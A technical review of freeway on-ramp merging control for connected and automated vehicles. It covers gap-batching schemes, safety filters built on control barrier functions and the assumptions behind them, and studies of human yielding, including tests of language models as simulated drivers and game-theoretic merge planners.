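Opening a separate gap for each ramp car repeatedly disturbs mainline traffic. *Improving Freeway Merging Efficiency via Flow-Level Coordination of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhu, Tasic and Qu, 2021) proposes grouping ramp cars and opening one large gap for the whole group.

The ramp cars stop at a waiting line. Once enough of them have arrived, a control centre asks one mainline car to slow down at a set distance from the merge point. The cars behind it also slow down and follow more closely at the lower speed, which frees road space. The control centre releases the waiting cars as a platoon, timed to reach the merge point at the same time as the gap and at the mainline car's new speed.

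If the mainline headway is *h*, the normal speed *v*, the reduced speed *v*_c and the slowing distance *d*, the headway in front of the slowed car grows to

h + d/v_c − d/v.

The gap must be at least (*n* + 1)*h*_c for a batch of *n* cars, where *h*_c is the headway at the reduced speed. With 1,800 mainline and 500 ramp vehicles an hour, the best plan is to slow one mainline car from 120 to 82 km/h at 1,266 m before the merge point. The car arrives 17.4 s later, so its headway grows from 2 to 19.4 s. This is enough for fifteen ramp cars, which need 16 × 1.16 = 18.5 s. The first ramp car waits about 100 s for the batch to fill.

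The control centre must wait for the slowdown to clear before starting another round, because overlapping slowdowns can build up into a jam. Busier ramps therefore need larger batches.

Zhu, Tasic and Qu simulated six levels of traffic on a single-lane mainline, with ten two-hour runs for each. The uncontrolled case used the same vehicle models without the coordination.

| Mainline / ramp flow (vehicles per hour) | Cars per batch | Ramp delay, uncontrolled → coordinated | Average delay of all vehicles, uncontrolled → coordinated |
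|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 / 300 | 4 | 15.7 → 21.5 s | 3.3 → 4.1 s |
| 1,600 / 400 | 7 | 30.4 → 31.8 s | 8.1 → 7.7 s |
| 1,600 / 500 | 12 | 49.6 → 45.3 s | 32.8 → 13.2 s |
| 1,800 / 300 | 5 | 56.6 → 28.0 s | 11.5 → 4.8 s |
| 1,800 / 400 | 8 | 71.8 → 36.9 s | 42.0 → 8.8 s |
| 1,800 / 500 | 15 | 72.8 → 57.6 s | 198.3 → 16.6 s |

In the lightest traffic, stopping the ramp cars does more harm than good, and Zhu, Tasic and Qu recommend switching the system on only above a certain flow. The 92 per cent reduction in the last row is so large because the mainline jammed without the system.

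The gains depend on short following distances. In the simulation, cars follow one another with a time gap of 0.9 s plus a distance of 1.5 m. If they kept 1.5 s, as M does in the running example, at most about 2,130 cars an hour could pass at 82 km/h, so the control centre could not fit in the 2,300 in the last row, however it arranged them. The scheme also needs a long ramp, because its formulas place the waiting line 250 to 435 m before the merge point.

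On a two-lane mainline, cars from the inner lane would soon fill a gap of 19 s. *Flow-level Coordination of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhu, Tasic and Qu, 2022) therefore bans moves from the inner lane to the outer one near the merge, but still allows moves the other way. With 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane and 500 on the ramp, no plan works unless some outer-lane cars move over. If these cars take up a tenth of the inner lane's spare capacity, batches of 17 cars work, and if they take up half, batches of 11 are enough. If they take up too much, the inner lane could jam.

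In the busiest two-lane case, with 2,200 vehicles an hour in each lane and 500 on the ramp, average delay fell from 78.8 to 10.7 s. Both versions directly control only the slowing car and the first car of each batch, but they assume that every vehicle is a CAV because any car might have to take on one of these roles. A control centre that could identify the CAVs might need fewer of them, but the cars behind would still have to close up as they do in the model.

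### Slowing a few chosen cars

Recent work on mixed traffic examines which CAVs should slow down and when. *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks* (2026) studies a road with two mainline lanes and an on-ramp lane that ends. Each plan specifies the stretch of road where it is triggered, the CAVs that take part, the speed each should hold, how long to wait before starting and how long to hold that speed. The chosen CAVs still control their own lane changes, and they return to their usual driving policy afterwards. The plan influences human drivers only through the CAVs ahead of them.

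MPC can also set speed limits for all the CAVs on a stretch of road. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* (2026) tested this in simulation. Without control, the ramp queue reached its storage limit of 170 vehicles and spilled back beyond the ramp for 44 minutes. A basic MPC scheme limited the queue to 56 vehicles, and the paper's own version, designed for uncertainty about the mix of vehicles, limited it to 20. The jam started further downstream, where the mainline loses a lane, and grew back to the ramp. At a site like this, opening gaps beside the ramp would not address the bottleneck that causes the jam.

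## Keeping the merge safe when the plan fails

A speed plan can fail suddenly. For example, a car may be following its plan at 26 m/s, 47 m behind its leader, when the leader brakes. A car from the next lane may cut in, or a position report may be off by 5 m. M, the mainline car that agreed to open a gap, may withdraw because traffic ahead of it has slowed.

Replanning handles gradual changes, but a plan can become unsafe between updates. Many schemes therefore add a safety filter, which checks the planned acceleration many times a second and changes it only as much as needed to keep a safety condition true.

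### How the filter limits acceleration

Safety filters for merging usually rely on control barrier functions. Such a function measures how much safety margin is left. For a car behind another, it is the spacing left over beyond the required distance:

b = z − φv − δ.

Here *z* is the distance to the car ahead, *v* is the car's own speed, φ is a reaction time and δ is a constant. *Bridging the Gap between Optimal Trajectory Planning and Safety-Critical Control* (Xiao, Cassandras and Belta, 2020) sets φ to 1.8 s and δ to zero, so a car at 26 m/s must stay at least 46.8 m behind the car ahead.

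To keep *b* from falling below zero, the filter limits its rate of decrease to *kb*. With *k* = 1 per second, a surplus of 10 m may shrink at up to 10 m/s, a surplus of 2 m at up to 2 m/s, and a surplus of zero not at all.

If the leader drives at *v*ₚ and the car accelerates at *u*, the surplus changes at the rate vₚ − v − φu, because the required distance grows with speed. This rate must be at least −kb, which gives

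u ≤ (vₚ − v + kb) / φ.

A car travelling at 26 m/s behind a leader at 24 m/s may accelerate at up to 4.4 m/s² if it has 10 m to spare, so the filter leaves almost any plan unchanged. With 2 m to spare, the car may not accelerate, and with nothing to spare it must brake at 1.1 m/s². In the simplest version of the filter, the car uses the planned acceleration or the limit, whichever is lower.

A reaction time of 1.8 s is a cautious assumption. At 30 m/s, with cars 5 m long, it allows about 1,830 vehicles an hour past the merge point from both roads together. The mainline in the running example already carries 1,800 an hour, which leaves room for about 30 from the ramp.

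If the car ahead in the passing order is on the other road, the distance to it matters only at the merge point. Xiao and colleagues therefore increase the reaction time from zero at the start of the control zone to 1.8 s at the merge point. This makes the filter hard to satisfy early on, because changing speed then barely affects the required distance. If both cars are doing 24 m/s in a 400 m zone and the surplus is zero, the following car must brake at 1.4 m/s² at the merge point, 2.9 m/s² halfway through the zone, and an impossible 11.5 m/s² just 50 m into it.

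### Tests against simulated human drivers

Xiao and colleagues compared filtered CAVs with the human-driver models in the traffic simulator Vissim, on two single-lane roads.

| Mainline to ramp arrivals | Mainline time, human → CAV | Ramp time, human → CAV | Average fuel, human → CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 18.3 → 18.1 s | 37.0 → 18.1 s | 39.9 → 32.0 mL |
| 1 : 1 | 18.0 → 18.2 s | 32.3 → 18.1 s | 37.0 → 31.0 mL |
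| 1 : 3 | 17.9 → 18.1 s | 31.6 → 18.0 s | 30.5 → 33.5 mL |

In the last row, the CAVs used more fuel because many of the simulated human drivers stopped on the ramp and crossed the merge point slowly, and the measurement ended before they regained speed. When the measurement continued for another 400 m, the CAVs used 37 per cent less.

Almost all the time saved went to the ramp cars. The simulated human drivers gave the mainline priority, whereas the CAVs passed in order of arrival, so the table mostly measures the effect of changing the order. A comparison with the exact optimum is a better test of the filter. At one setting of the trade-off between time and effort, the filtered car took 17.12 s, compared with 17.05 s for the optimum, and needed 13 per cent more effort. Each step took less than 0.01 s to compute, far less than the exact solution.

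### When the brakes are too weak

Suppose a car at 14 m/s cuts in ahead of the car at 26 m/s and leaves it with *b* = 0. The filter then requires (14 − 26) / 1.8 = −6.7 m/s², but the car's brakes deliver only 5 m/s². No acceleration satisfies both limits, so the problem is infeasible and the filter's guarantee no longer holds.

A collision doesn't necessarily follow. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² and the other car holds its speed, *b* dips to −0.9 m after 0.6 s and then recovers. If the cut-in had left 1 m to spare, the filter would still have required braking at an impossible 6.1 m/s², but *b* would never have fallen below 0.1 m. Sabouni, Cassandras and colleagues (2022) also note in *Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles with Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* that the filter's condition is stricter than the distance rule it protects, so a car can violate the condition without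 breaking the rule.

Xu, Xiao and Cassandras (2022), in *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, add a second limit that makes the car act earlier. When *b* is zero, the required braking is the closing speed divided by φ. Brakes that deliver *B* can manage this as long as the closing speed is at most φB, which is 1.8 × 5 = 9 m/s here. The unused part of that allowance becomes another barrier function, and the same steps as before give

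u ≤ uₚ + k (φB − (v − vₚ)),

where *u*ₚ is the leader's acceleration. A car closing at 8 m/s on a leader at steady speed may then accelerate at no more than 1 m/s². At 9 m/s, it must brake at least as hard as its leader.

The proof shows that a car that starts within these limits always has a permitted acceleration, but it holds only if all cars share the same braking limit. Suppose two cars travel at 26 m/s with *b* = 0, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s². Under the basic filter, a follower that can brake at only 5 m/s² needs to brake harder than it can after about 1.8 s. In this case, it still stops about 3 m behind the leader.

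The proof also doesn't cover the cut-in above, because the closing speed of 12 m/s exceeds the 9 m/s allowance. The closing speed is too high even when a mainline car at 30 m/s ends up behind a ramp car that merged at 20 m/s. Xu, Xiao and Cassandras suggest a preparatory zone where cars adjust their speeds before entering the control zone, but a driver who cuts in further along won't have made that adjustment.

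Their simulations gave the cars weak brakes, limited to 2 m/s². The basic filter failed for some cars, and they reran two of those cases with the added limit. In one, a car had come too close to the car ahead in its own lane. In the other, two cars from different roads were heading for a possible crash at the merge point, three seconds after the filter could no longer find an acceptable action. The added limit prevented both failures by making the cars slow down sooner. It worked as the proof says in these two hand-picked cases, but they don't show how often traffic would need it.

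### Wrong measurements and late updates

If a message reports the leader 5 m too far ahead, the filter overestimates *b* by 5 m and allows 2.8 m/s² too much acceleration. If the error has a known limit, a designer can subtract the worst case in advance. Xiao and colleagues simulated random disturbances of up to 2 m/s in speed and 0.2 m/s² in acceleration. To cover these, the designer must subtract 2 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 2.36 m/s from the formula's numerator, which lowers every acceleration limit by 1.3 m/s².

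If nobody knows how large the error can be, their filter waits until *b* turns negative and then makes it grow again at a rate *c*:

u ≤ (vₚ − v − c) / φ.

The car recovers, but for a while it is closer than the rule allows.

The safety condition can also fail between updates, because a typical filter computes an acceleration and holds it until the next update. Sabouni and colleagues replaced the fixed timetable with event-triggered updates. A car recalculates when it has moved a set distance or changed speed by a set amount since its last calculation, or when the car ahead of it, in its lane or in the passing order, has done so. Each calculation uses the worst combination of positions and speeds within those bounds, so the chosen acceleration stays safe until the next event.

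In simulations with updates every 0.05 s, between 315 and 341 calculations per run had no solution, roughly 1 per cent of the total. When events triggered the updates instead, with thresholds of 1.5 m and 0.5 m/s, the failures fell to between 20 and 42 per run, and the cars needed about half as many calculations. Average travel time rose by 0.2 to 0.4 s because planning for the worst case makes the cars more cautious. The remaining failures came from weak brakes, so better timing of the updates can't prevent them.

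In a follow-up study, Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small mobile robots. The robots drove at up to 1 m/s on two tracks, each about 3 m long, that met at a merge point. A laboratory motion-tracking system measured their positions 30 times a second, and a laptop acted as coordinator. Five robots merged while keeping the required distances throughout. For a second test, the team chose starting positions for two robots that would expose the weakness of updating at fixed intervals. With updates every 0.05 s, the robots came closer together than the required merging distance. With event-triggered updates, they kept the required distance in both settings tested.

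The robot experiments show that the calculations run in real time on real hardware with imperfect measurements. They provide little evidence about highway braking, since a robot moving at 1 m/s with 2 m/s² brakes stops in 25 cm. The guarantee also requires measurement errors to stay smaller than the bounds that trigger an update. Laboratory tracking easily meets this requirement, but satellite positioning errors of 1 to 5 m could exceed a bound of 1.5 m.

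### When a partner does something else

The merging method described earlier, which sets no order, relied on every car doing its share of the slowing. Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic address this weakness in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. In their method, each car calculates what every nearby car should do, carries out only its own part, and compares the others' actual speeds with the speeds it expected. It then feeds the difference back into its safety condition.

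For example, the ramp car may predict that M will slow to 28 m/s, while M stays at 30 m/s. The ramp car then adds the 2 m/s difference to its next calculations and does more of the slowing itself. It smooths the difference over about 0.4 s, and slower smoothing may require a larger safety margin. The method needs only the standard status messages and a radio range of 75 to 100 m.

In one simulation, two mainline cars and two ramp cars approached at 20 m/s, with each ramp car within 10 cm of being level with a mainline car. They merged without a collision, and none slowed below 5 m/s. But a car could still have slowed from 20 m/s to as little as 5 m/s, and on a highway the drivers behind would have to react to such a severe slowdown.

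### Filters around learned policies

Some control software learns a driving policy by trial and error in simulation (a later section covers the training). Penalizing collisions makes the policy safer but can't rule them out, especially on roads not used in training. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) presents a filter for these policies.

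Before a car carries out an action, their filter predicts what would happen if every car then made an emergency stop, braking as hard as possible along its own route until it stood still. The filter permits the action only if all the cars would stay clear of one another and of the lane edges. If the policy's proposed action fails this check, the filter searches for a permitted action close to it. If it finds none, the car starts the emergency stop, which is always available because the filter already checked it at the previous step.

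They tested the filter on simulated copies of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany, using ten policies deliberately left unsafe. Each row below covers 60 one-minute runs.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the guarantee lapsed | Emergency stops per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| Five filters that look one step ahead | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 | – |
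| Switching straight to braking when an action fails the check | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| The new filter | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a calculation that had no solution. The new filter took 12.6 ms per step, well within the 100 ms between updates.

In another test, filtered policies replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout, over 115 km of driving. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s. The ride was less smooth, with about four times as much jerk (the rate of change of acceleration).

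The policies saved time by entering smaller gaps than human drivers did. Human drivers were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car only when it was at least 3.9 s away, compared with 1.4 s for the policies. In one case, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let the other in. The filter contains no right-of-way rule, so it permits any entry that it can prove safe. A ramp car with the same filter could push into mainline traffic that has priority, so a designer would need to add a priority rule.

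### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Sensing and messages | Braking | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | Exact data, or errors with a known limit | The brakes can always deliver what the filter requires | Each car knows the speed and position of the cars it must follow |
| Filter with the added closing-speed limit | Exact data and frequent updates | All cars have the same braking limit | Nobody appears too close or too slow |
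| Event-triggered filter | Errors smaller than the update bounds | As for the basic filter | Each car reports when it reaches a bound |
| Filter that checks a full stop | Reliable messages without delay | The limits of every car are known | All are CAVs that run the filter on known routes |

The last row is the most demanding. In the tests, cars had to keep just 10 cm apart. At 30 m/s, a radio delay that made a follower brake 0.1 s late would add 3 m to its travel, 30 times that gap. The tests used only CAVs, on urban roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

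### The last point for stopping

The end of the acceleration lane stays fixed whatever the vehicles negotiate. If the basic filter treated it as a stationary leader, it would react too late, because the filter's required distance grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 29 m/s and 81 m from the lane end, *b* is 81 − 52 = 29 m, so the filter lets the car hold its speed even though stopping at 5 m/s² takes 84 m.

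A ramp car therefore needs a separate check based on its stopping distance,

d = vτ + v² / 2B,

where τ is the delay before the brakes act. Suppose the car enters a 230 m lane at 20 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s². After 4.5 s it has covered 110 m and is doing 29 m/s. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 14.5 + 105 = 120 m to stop, exactly what is left of the lane. This is its last stopping point, less than halfway along. If it must brake more gently, at 2 m/s², the point comes after 59 m, or 2.6 s. A car that stays at 20 m/s can wait until it has covered 170 m, but it would then merge 10 m/s too slowly.

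The ramp car should abort the merge unless, by the last stopping point, it has confirmed with its own sensors that the gap exists and M's latest message still shows the agreed plan. The 75 m taper after the lane is best kept as a reserve for wet roads and late braking.

The filters mostly exchange positions and speeds, so the ramp car has to announce an abort through the negotiation messages. In ETSI's scheme, it could replace its reference trajectory with one that stops before the lane end and cancel the request using the request's identification number. It should start braking without waiting for a reply. Since a message can get lost, M should also treat visible braking by the ramp car as an abort.

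M can then return to its normal following distance behind its real leader. If it has already opened the full 25 m, it can close up by driving 2 m/s faster for 12.5 s, or leave the gap for the next ramp car. It should keep the gap open until the ramp car is clearly staying in its lane.

If M was following a projected image of the ramp car, its software must delete the image at once. Otherwise M will brake in response to a car that is no longer merging. If the ramp car brakes at 4 m/s² and M has no spacing to spare, M would be braking at 1.7 m/s² after one second, needlessly slowing the traffic behind it. The coordinator also has to take the ramp car off its list and plan a new merge, with a much larger gap if the car has stopped. As explained earlier, the legal risk of waiting at the end of the lane is small.

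Past the last stopping point, the car may have to enter a gap that is too short. In the original 55 m gap at 30 m/s, it would have 25 m of space in front and 25 m behind. The basic filter would compute *b* = 25 − 54 = −29 m and require braking at 16 m/s², so the car would brake as hard as it could right in front of M. The recovery rule for unknown errors is much safer. With *c* = 1 m/s, the value Xiao and colleagues used, the car would at first brake at only 0.6 m/s² and would rebuild the missing distance over about 29 s.

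## Merging among human drivers: judging who will yield

When a person is driving M, the mainline car behind the gap, the ramp car has no message to rely on. It must judge from M's movements whether M will make room, while M's driver makes a similar judgement about the ramp car. The driver may ease off if the ramp car speeds up and signals early, or close the gap if it hangs back.

Many planners first predict where other cars will go and then plan around that prediction, as if their own car couldn't affect what the others do. In dense traffic, such a planner may never find a long enough gap, so the car waits indefinitely. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. To avoid it, the ramp car has to predict and plan together, considering how M's driver would respond to each move it might make.

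### Who goes first when nobody has priority

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, studied how two drivers settle who yields. Each pair of drivers saw two cars from above, on roads that joined, and controlled only the accelerator and brake. Neither car had priority. The cars came out of a tunnel about 50 m before the merge point, on course to collide if neither driver reacted. The researchers asked drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a crash, and made them wait 20 seconds after each crash.

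Nine pairs drove 11 starting situations ten times each, which makes 990 merges. Twenty-eight ended in a collision, leaving 962 for the analysis of who went first.

A car's projected lead is how far ahead it would be at the merge point if both cars kept their speed. The car with the projected lead usually went first. For the same projected lead, however, a faster car was less likely to go first. Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026), in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, fitted the 962 merges with a formula that, without a small left–right bias, reads

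ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.11h − 3.30Δv.

Here *p* is the chance that a driver goes first, *h* is that driver's projected lead in metres and Δv is how much faster the driver starts, in m/s. A driver with a projected lead of 4 m and no speed advantage has a 99 per cent chance of going first. If that driver also starts 0.8 m/s faster, the chance falls to 86 per cent. With the same extra speed but no projected lead, it is only 7 per cent.

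Siebinga and colleagues explain this by the order in which the cars left the tunnel. The faster car usually left later, because it has to start further back to arrive at the same moment as a slower car, and drivers seem to give way to the car they see in front. The formula suggests that they also make some allowance for speed. The cars were about five seconds from the merge point, so if drivers had looked only at who was ahead at the tunnel exit, 1 m/s of extra speed would have cancelled 5 m of projected lead, but it cancelled about 3 m.

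Most pairs of drivers agreed on who would go first almost at once, with one accelerating and the other slowing as soon as they gained control. Pairs took longest to get off a collision course when neither car had any advantage. Drivers chose an acceleration and held it until something prompted a new decision, rather than adjusting their speed continuously. A driver who hasn't yet reacted to an automated car has therefore not necessarily refused to yield.

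The speeds in this experiment differed by at most 0.8 m/s, but a ramp car may be 10 m/s slower than mainline traffic, so the formula shouldn't be applied directly to a highway. Each driver also met the same opponent 110 times and could learn that person's habits.

In a later, more realistic experiment, described in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) gave drivers virtual-reality headsets and steering wheels and simulated a proper merging lane with a speed limit of 80 km/h. The car already on the highway usually stayed in front. Legal priority and habits of courtesy, which the first experiment removed, probably matter a good deal on real roads.

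### Language models as stand-in drivers

Developers test automated vehicles in simulated traffic, which requires simulated human drivers. Mohammad and colleagues tried two general-purpose language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as drivers in the simplified merge from the first experiment. Each model received the positions and speeds as text once a second and returned a plan of accelerations. Two copies of the same model drove against each other in 110 merges, without any training on the human data.

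| Measure | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of projected lead (per m) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| Effect of extra speed (per m/s) | −3.30 | −0.57 (not significant) | +2.12 |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.9 m | 9.3 m | 3.8 m |
| Merges in which both cars clearly changed speed | 53% | 95% | 43% |
| Collisions | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |

Like people, both models tended to let the car with the projected lead go first and held their acceleration constant for a while before changing it. Neither reproduced the effect of speed. With o3, the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance, and with Gemini it was reversed, so the faster car was more likely to go first.

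Gemini left almost the same average gap as human drivers but crashed nine times as often, so a stand-in driver that matches people on average can still be useless for a safety test. An automated car tested against Gemini would face far too many collisions. One tested against o3 might look better than it is, because o3 leaves more than twice the normal gap.

The wording of the prompt also affected each model differently. When Mohammad and colleagues stopped asking for an explicit decision to go first or yield, o3 began to show the effect of speed seen in human drivers, but Gemini's collision rate rose to 38 per cent. Removing the instruction to drive like a human cut Gemini's rate to 15 per cent. Newer models may do better, but they would first need the same comparison with human data.

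### The merge as a game

Game theory describes choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Kita first modeled merging as a game in 1999, according to the review in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026). The ramp car can merge or wait, and the mainline car can give way or not. Kita scored the outcomes by time to collision, and Liu and colleagues later added the effect on travel.

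The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Each cell lists the ramp car's payoff first, then M's. A conflict that forces both cars to brake hard lowers each one's payoff by 10, waiting lowers the ramp car's by 3, and giving way lowers M's by 1.

| | M gives way | M holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Ramp car merges** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |
| **Ramp car waits** | −3, −1 | −3, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, the ramp car merges and M gives way, and in the other, the ramp car waits and M holds speed. This is a version of the game of chicken, and the drivers can't tell from the table alone which of the two outcomes to expect.

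If the ramp car estimates that M will give way with probability *p*, merging has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *p*), which beats waiting when *p* is above 0.7. Near the end of the lane, where the payoff for waiting might be −8 instead of −3, the threshold drops to 0.2, and a car that followed the table would merge even when the chance of a conflict was almost 80 per cent. A designer could prevent this by setting the payoff for a conflict at −1,000. But with a waiting payoff of −3, *p* would then have to exceed 0.997, and the car would hardly ever merge in dense traffic. Much of such a planner's apparent judgement comes from the numbers its designer puts into the table.

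People don't always choose the better option, so newer models use a quantal response, in which better options are more likely but never certain. Suppose M's driver thinks that the ramp car is as likely to merge as to wait. Holding speed then costs 5 on average, compared with 1 for giving way. The chance of giving way is

1 / (1 + e^(−λ × 4)),

where λ describes how consistently the driver picks the better option. At λ = 0.5, the driver gives way 88 per cent of the time and holds speed in the other 12 per cent, although holding is the worse choice.

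Song estimated the game's payoffs from recorded driving on German highways instead of setting them by hand, and used the game to predict when a driver would cut into a tight gap. At best, 51 per cent of the predicted cut-ins happened, compared with 4.4 per cent for an earlier game model with payoffs taken from physics. The earlier model was at a disadvantage because it covered lane changes in general. Song's models also predicted at most 49 per cent of the actual cut-ins, so an automated car that relied on them would miss at least half and would often brake for cut-ins that didn't happen.

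Siebinga and colleagues advise caution in using game theory to predict drivers, because many game models assume that people continually work out their best response, and the drivers in the simulator didn't. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, argue in effect that a game can be useful for computing what happens even if nobody solves it while driving. They fitted a game to 819 vehicles at intersections in Washington, D.C. Given only each vehicle's route, it predicted the positions of other vehicles with an average error of 7.4 m. Letting the simulated drivers respond to one another gave a real but small improvement of 0.33 m over a version in which they planned independently.

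The same work showed a weakness in learning from ordinary traffic. When the researchers simulated tighter conflicts than any in the recordings, 43 per cent ended in a collision. Recorded drivers rarely come that close, so the data don't show how strongly they would avoid one another. Khakpour and colleagues removed the collisions by setting two of the game's weights from safety and comfort targets and strengthening the penalty for contact, so the safe behaviour in those conflicts was not learned from drivers.

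Software can solve a two-car game fast enough for use on the road. In *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) did it in under 50 milliseconds and tried the method on an automated Renault Zoé that faced a human driver on a closed track in Versailles. Both cars turned left across an intersection. The Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s and let the other car clear first in one scenario, and went first in the second. These two low-speed demonstrations don't show how often the method would misjudge a driver.

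Two automated cars running the same software can make the same choice in a symmetrical situation, so both wait or both go. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite reports of cars from a single company blocking one another at narrow intersections and in parking lots. They propose that each car stay open to either going first or yielding, and let small differences in the other car's behaviour decide which it does. At an on-ramp, the end of the lane and the mainline's priority already break the symmetry, and two connected cars can exchange messages.

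### Predicting the response to each possible move

An interaction-aware planner makes a separate prediction for each candidate move. The payoff table shows why this helps. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers in M's position would make room if the ramp car showed intent to merge, and the other 40 per cent would hold their speed whatever it did. Merging outright carries an average penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so waiting, with a penalty of 3, is better.

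But the ramp car can also test M's driver. It signals, matches speed and moves towards the lane line without crossing it. Suppose this adds a penalty of 0.5. If M slows, the ramp car merges; otherwise it waits. The average penalty is 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7, lower than for either other choice.

This assumes the ramp car reads the reaction correctly, but M's driver may be slowing for a truck ahead. If a tenth of the drivers who won't make room happen to slow anyway, the average cost rises to about 2.0, but the test is still worthwhile with these payoffs. The car also has to finish the test before its last stopping point, which leaves little time on a short lane.

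A planner can choose badly if it predicts that every driver will react to it. If its prediction model has learned that drivers usually brake to avoid a car moving into their lane, the plan it rates safest may be to move over and rely on them to brake. In the example, such a planner would predict no penalty for merging, when the true average is 4.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, try to get the benefit of testing without this overconfidence. Their planner is a form of model predictive control that works by random sampling:

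1. It generates many variations of the car's current plan and groups similar ones.
2. For a typical plan from each group, a neural network trained on recorded traffic generates several possible reactions by the surrounding cars, each with a probability.
3. Each plan receives a cost, which includes the estimated chance of a collision across all those reactions.
4. The planner averages the plans, giving much more weight to cheap ones, carries out the first step and starts again.

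The estimated chance of collision is high if a plan leaves M's reaction unclear and lower if it prompts a clear reaction early. The planner therefore favours plans that test M's reaction, even without a specific instruction to do so.

Mustafa and colleagues compared the planner with four simpler ones in 20 simulated on-ramp merges, varying how cooperative the approaching driver was. All five planners used the same prediction network and sampling method.

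| How the planner predicts other cars | Collisions | Time to merge | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each plan, with updated probabilities (new planner) | 0% | 8.3 s | 2.5 m/s |
| Without regard to its own plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 1.5 m/s |
| Reactions to its previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s | 2.5 m/s |
| Only the most likely reaction to each plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 2.4 m/s |
| Several reactions to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 2.2 m/s |

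The planner that did not account for its effect on the other driver was the slowest, as expected from the frozen robot problem. The three simpler planners that modeled the other driver's reactions collided more often than this one, because they overestimated the probability that the driver would yield.

Twenty runs are too few to show that the new planner is safe. A planner with a true collision rate of 14 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing them all without a collision. The tests also used an urban simulator in which the cars moved no faster than a jogging pace. At 30 m/s, M covers 30 m during one second of watching for a reaction, so testing whether a driver will yield would take far more road. The simulated drivers followed a formula with an adjustable level of cooperation, and real drivers may be harder to predict.

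### Potential games and a field test

In a potential game, all the cars share one score. When a single car changes its action, the score changes by the same amount as that car's own payoff. Under the joint plan with the highest score, no car can therefore do better by changing its action alone.

The payoff table above happens to allow such a score. We can set it to 0 when the ramp car merges and M gives way. If M instead holds its speed, M loses 9 and the score falls to −9. If the ramp car then waits, it gains 7 and the score rises to −2. The two stable outcomes score 0 and −2, so the software picks the merge. The difference of 2 is the ramp car's loss from waiting minus M's loss from giving way, so the software gives the gap to the car that would lose more without it.

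If M's driver keeps accelerating, the software can raise its estimate of how much that driver dislikes giving way. Once the estimate passes 3, the other outcome scores higher, and the ramp car waits.

*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares each human driver's actions with its predictions, then adjusts its estimate of how much the driver cares about progress and about avoiding conflicts. It also gives more weight to the vehicles that affect the others most.

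They tested it at a simulated intersection without signals, not at a highway merge. They did 100 runs at each penetration rate, with about eight vehicles per run. The table gives the share of runs with a collision for their method and three of the six alternatives.

| Method | 37.5% CAVs | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential game | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
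| Virtual leaders | 5% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Search for a passing order | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Cooperative game | 9% | 11% | 18% | 10% | 9% | 0% |

The cooperative game did worst of these four because it assumes that everyone will cooperate. No method had a collision without human drivers, so a test with CAVs alone would have missed the differences in safety. With 37.5 per cent CAVs, all vehicles got through within 40 seconds without a collision in 93 per cent of runs when the adjustments were used and 79 per cent when they were not. However, the simulated human drivers' behaviour was based on another game model from the same research group, and this may have favoured a method based on similar reasoning.

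The field test used intersections and roundabouts at a Tongji University test site in Shanghai. It combined two or three real CAVs, which had safety drivers, with virtual human-driven cars, for a total of five to twelve vehicles.

In the first trial, two CAVs ran a start-up company's commercial software and encountered one real human driver. All three cars accelerated for about eight seconds, braked abruptly and stopped. The human driver left first, and the safety drivers had to take over at about 24 and 35 seconds to move the CAVs. In the second trial, Fang and colleagues used the potential game and added three virtual cars. When one of these sped up unexpectedly, the software reclassified it as aggressive and slowed a CAV to let it pass, and all the vehicles got through.

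The second trial was busier, but its human driver also received recommended speeds over the radio and chose to follow them after about three seconds. The advice may therefore explain part of the success. The trials show that the software runs on real cars in real time, but they don't provide a collision rate or include a highway merge.

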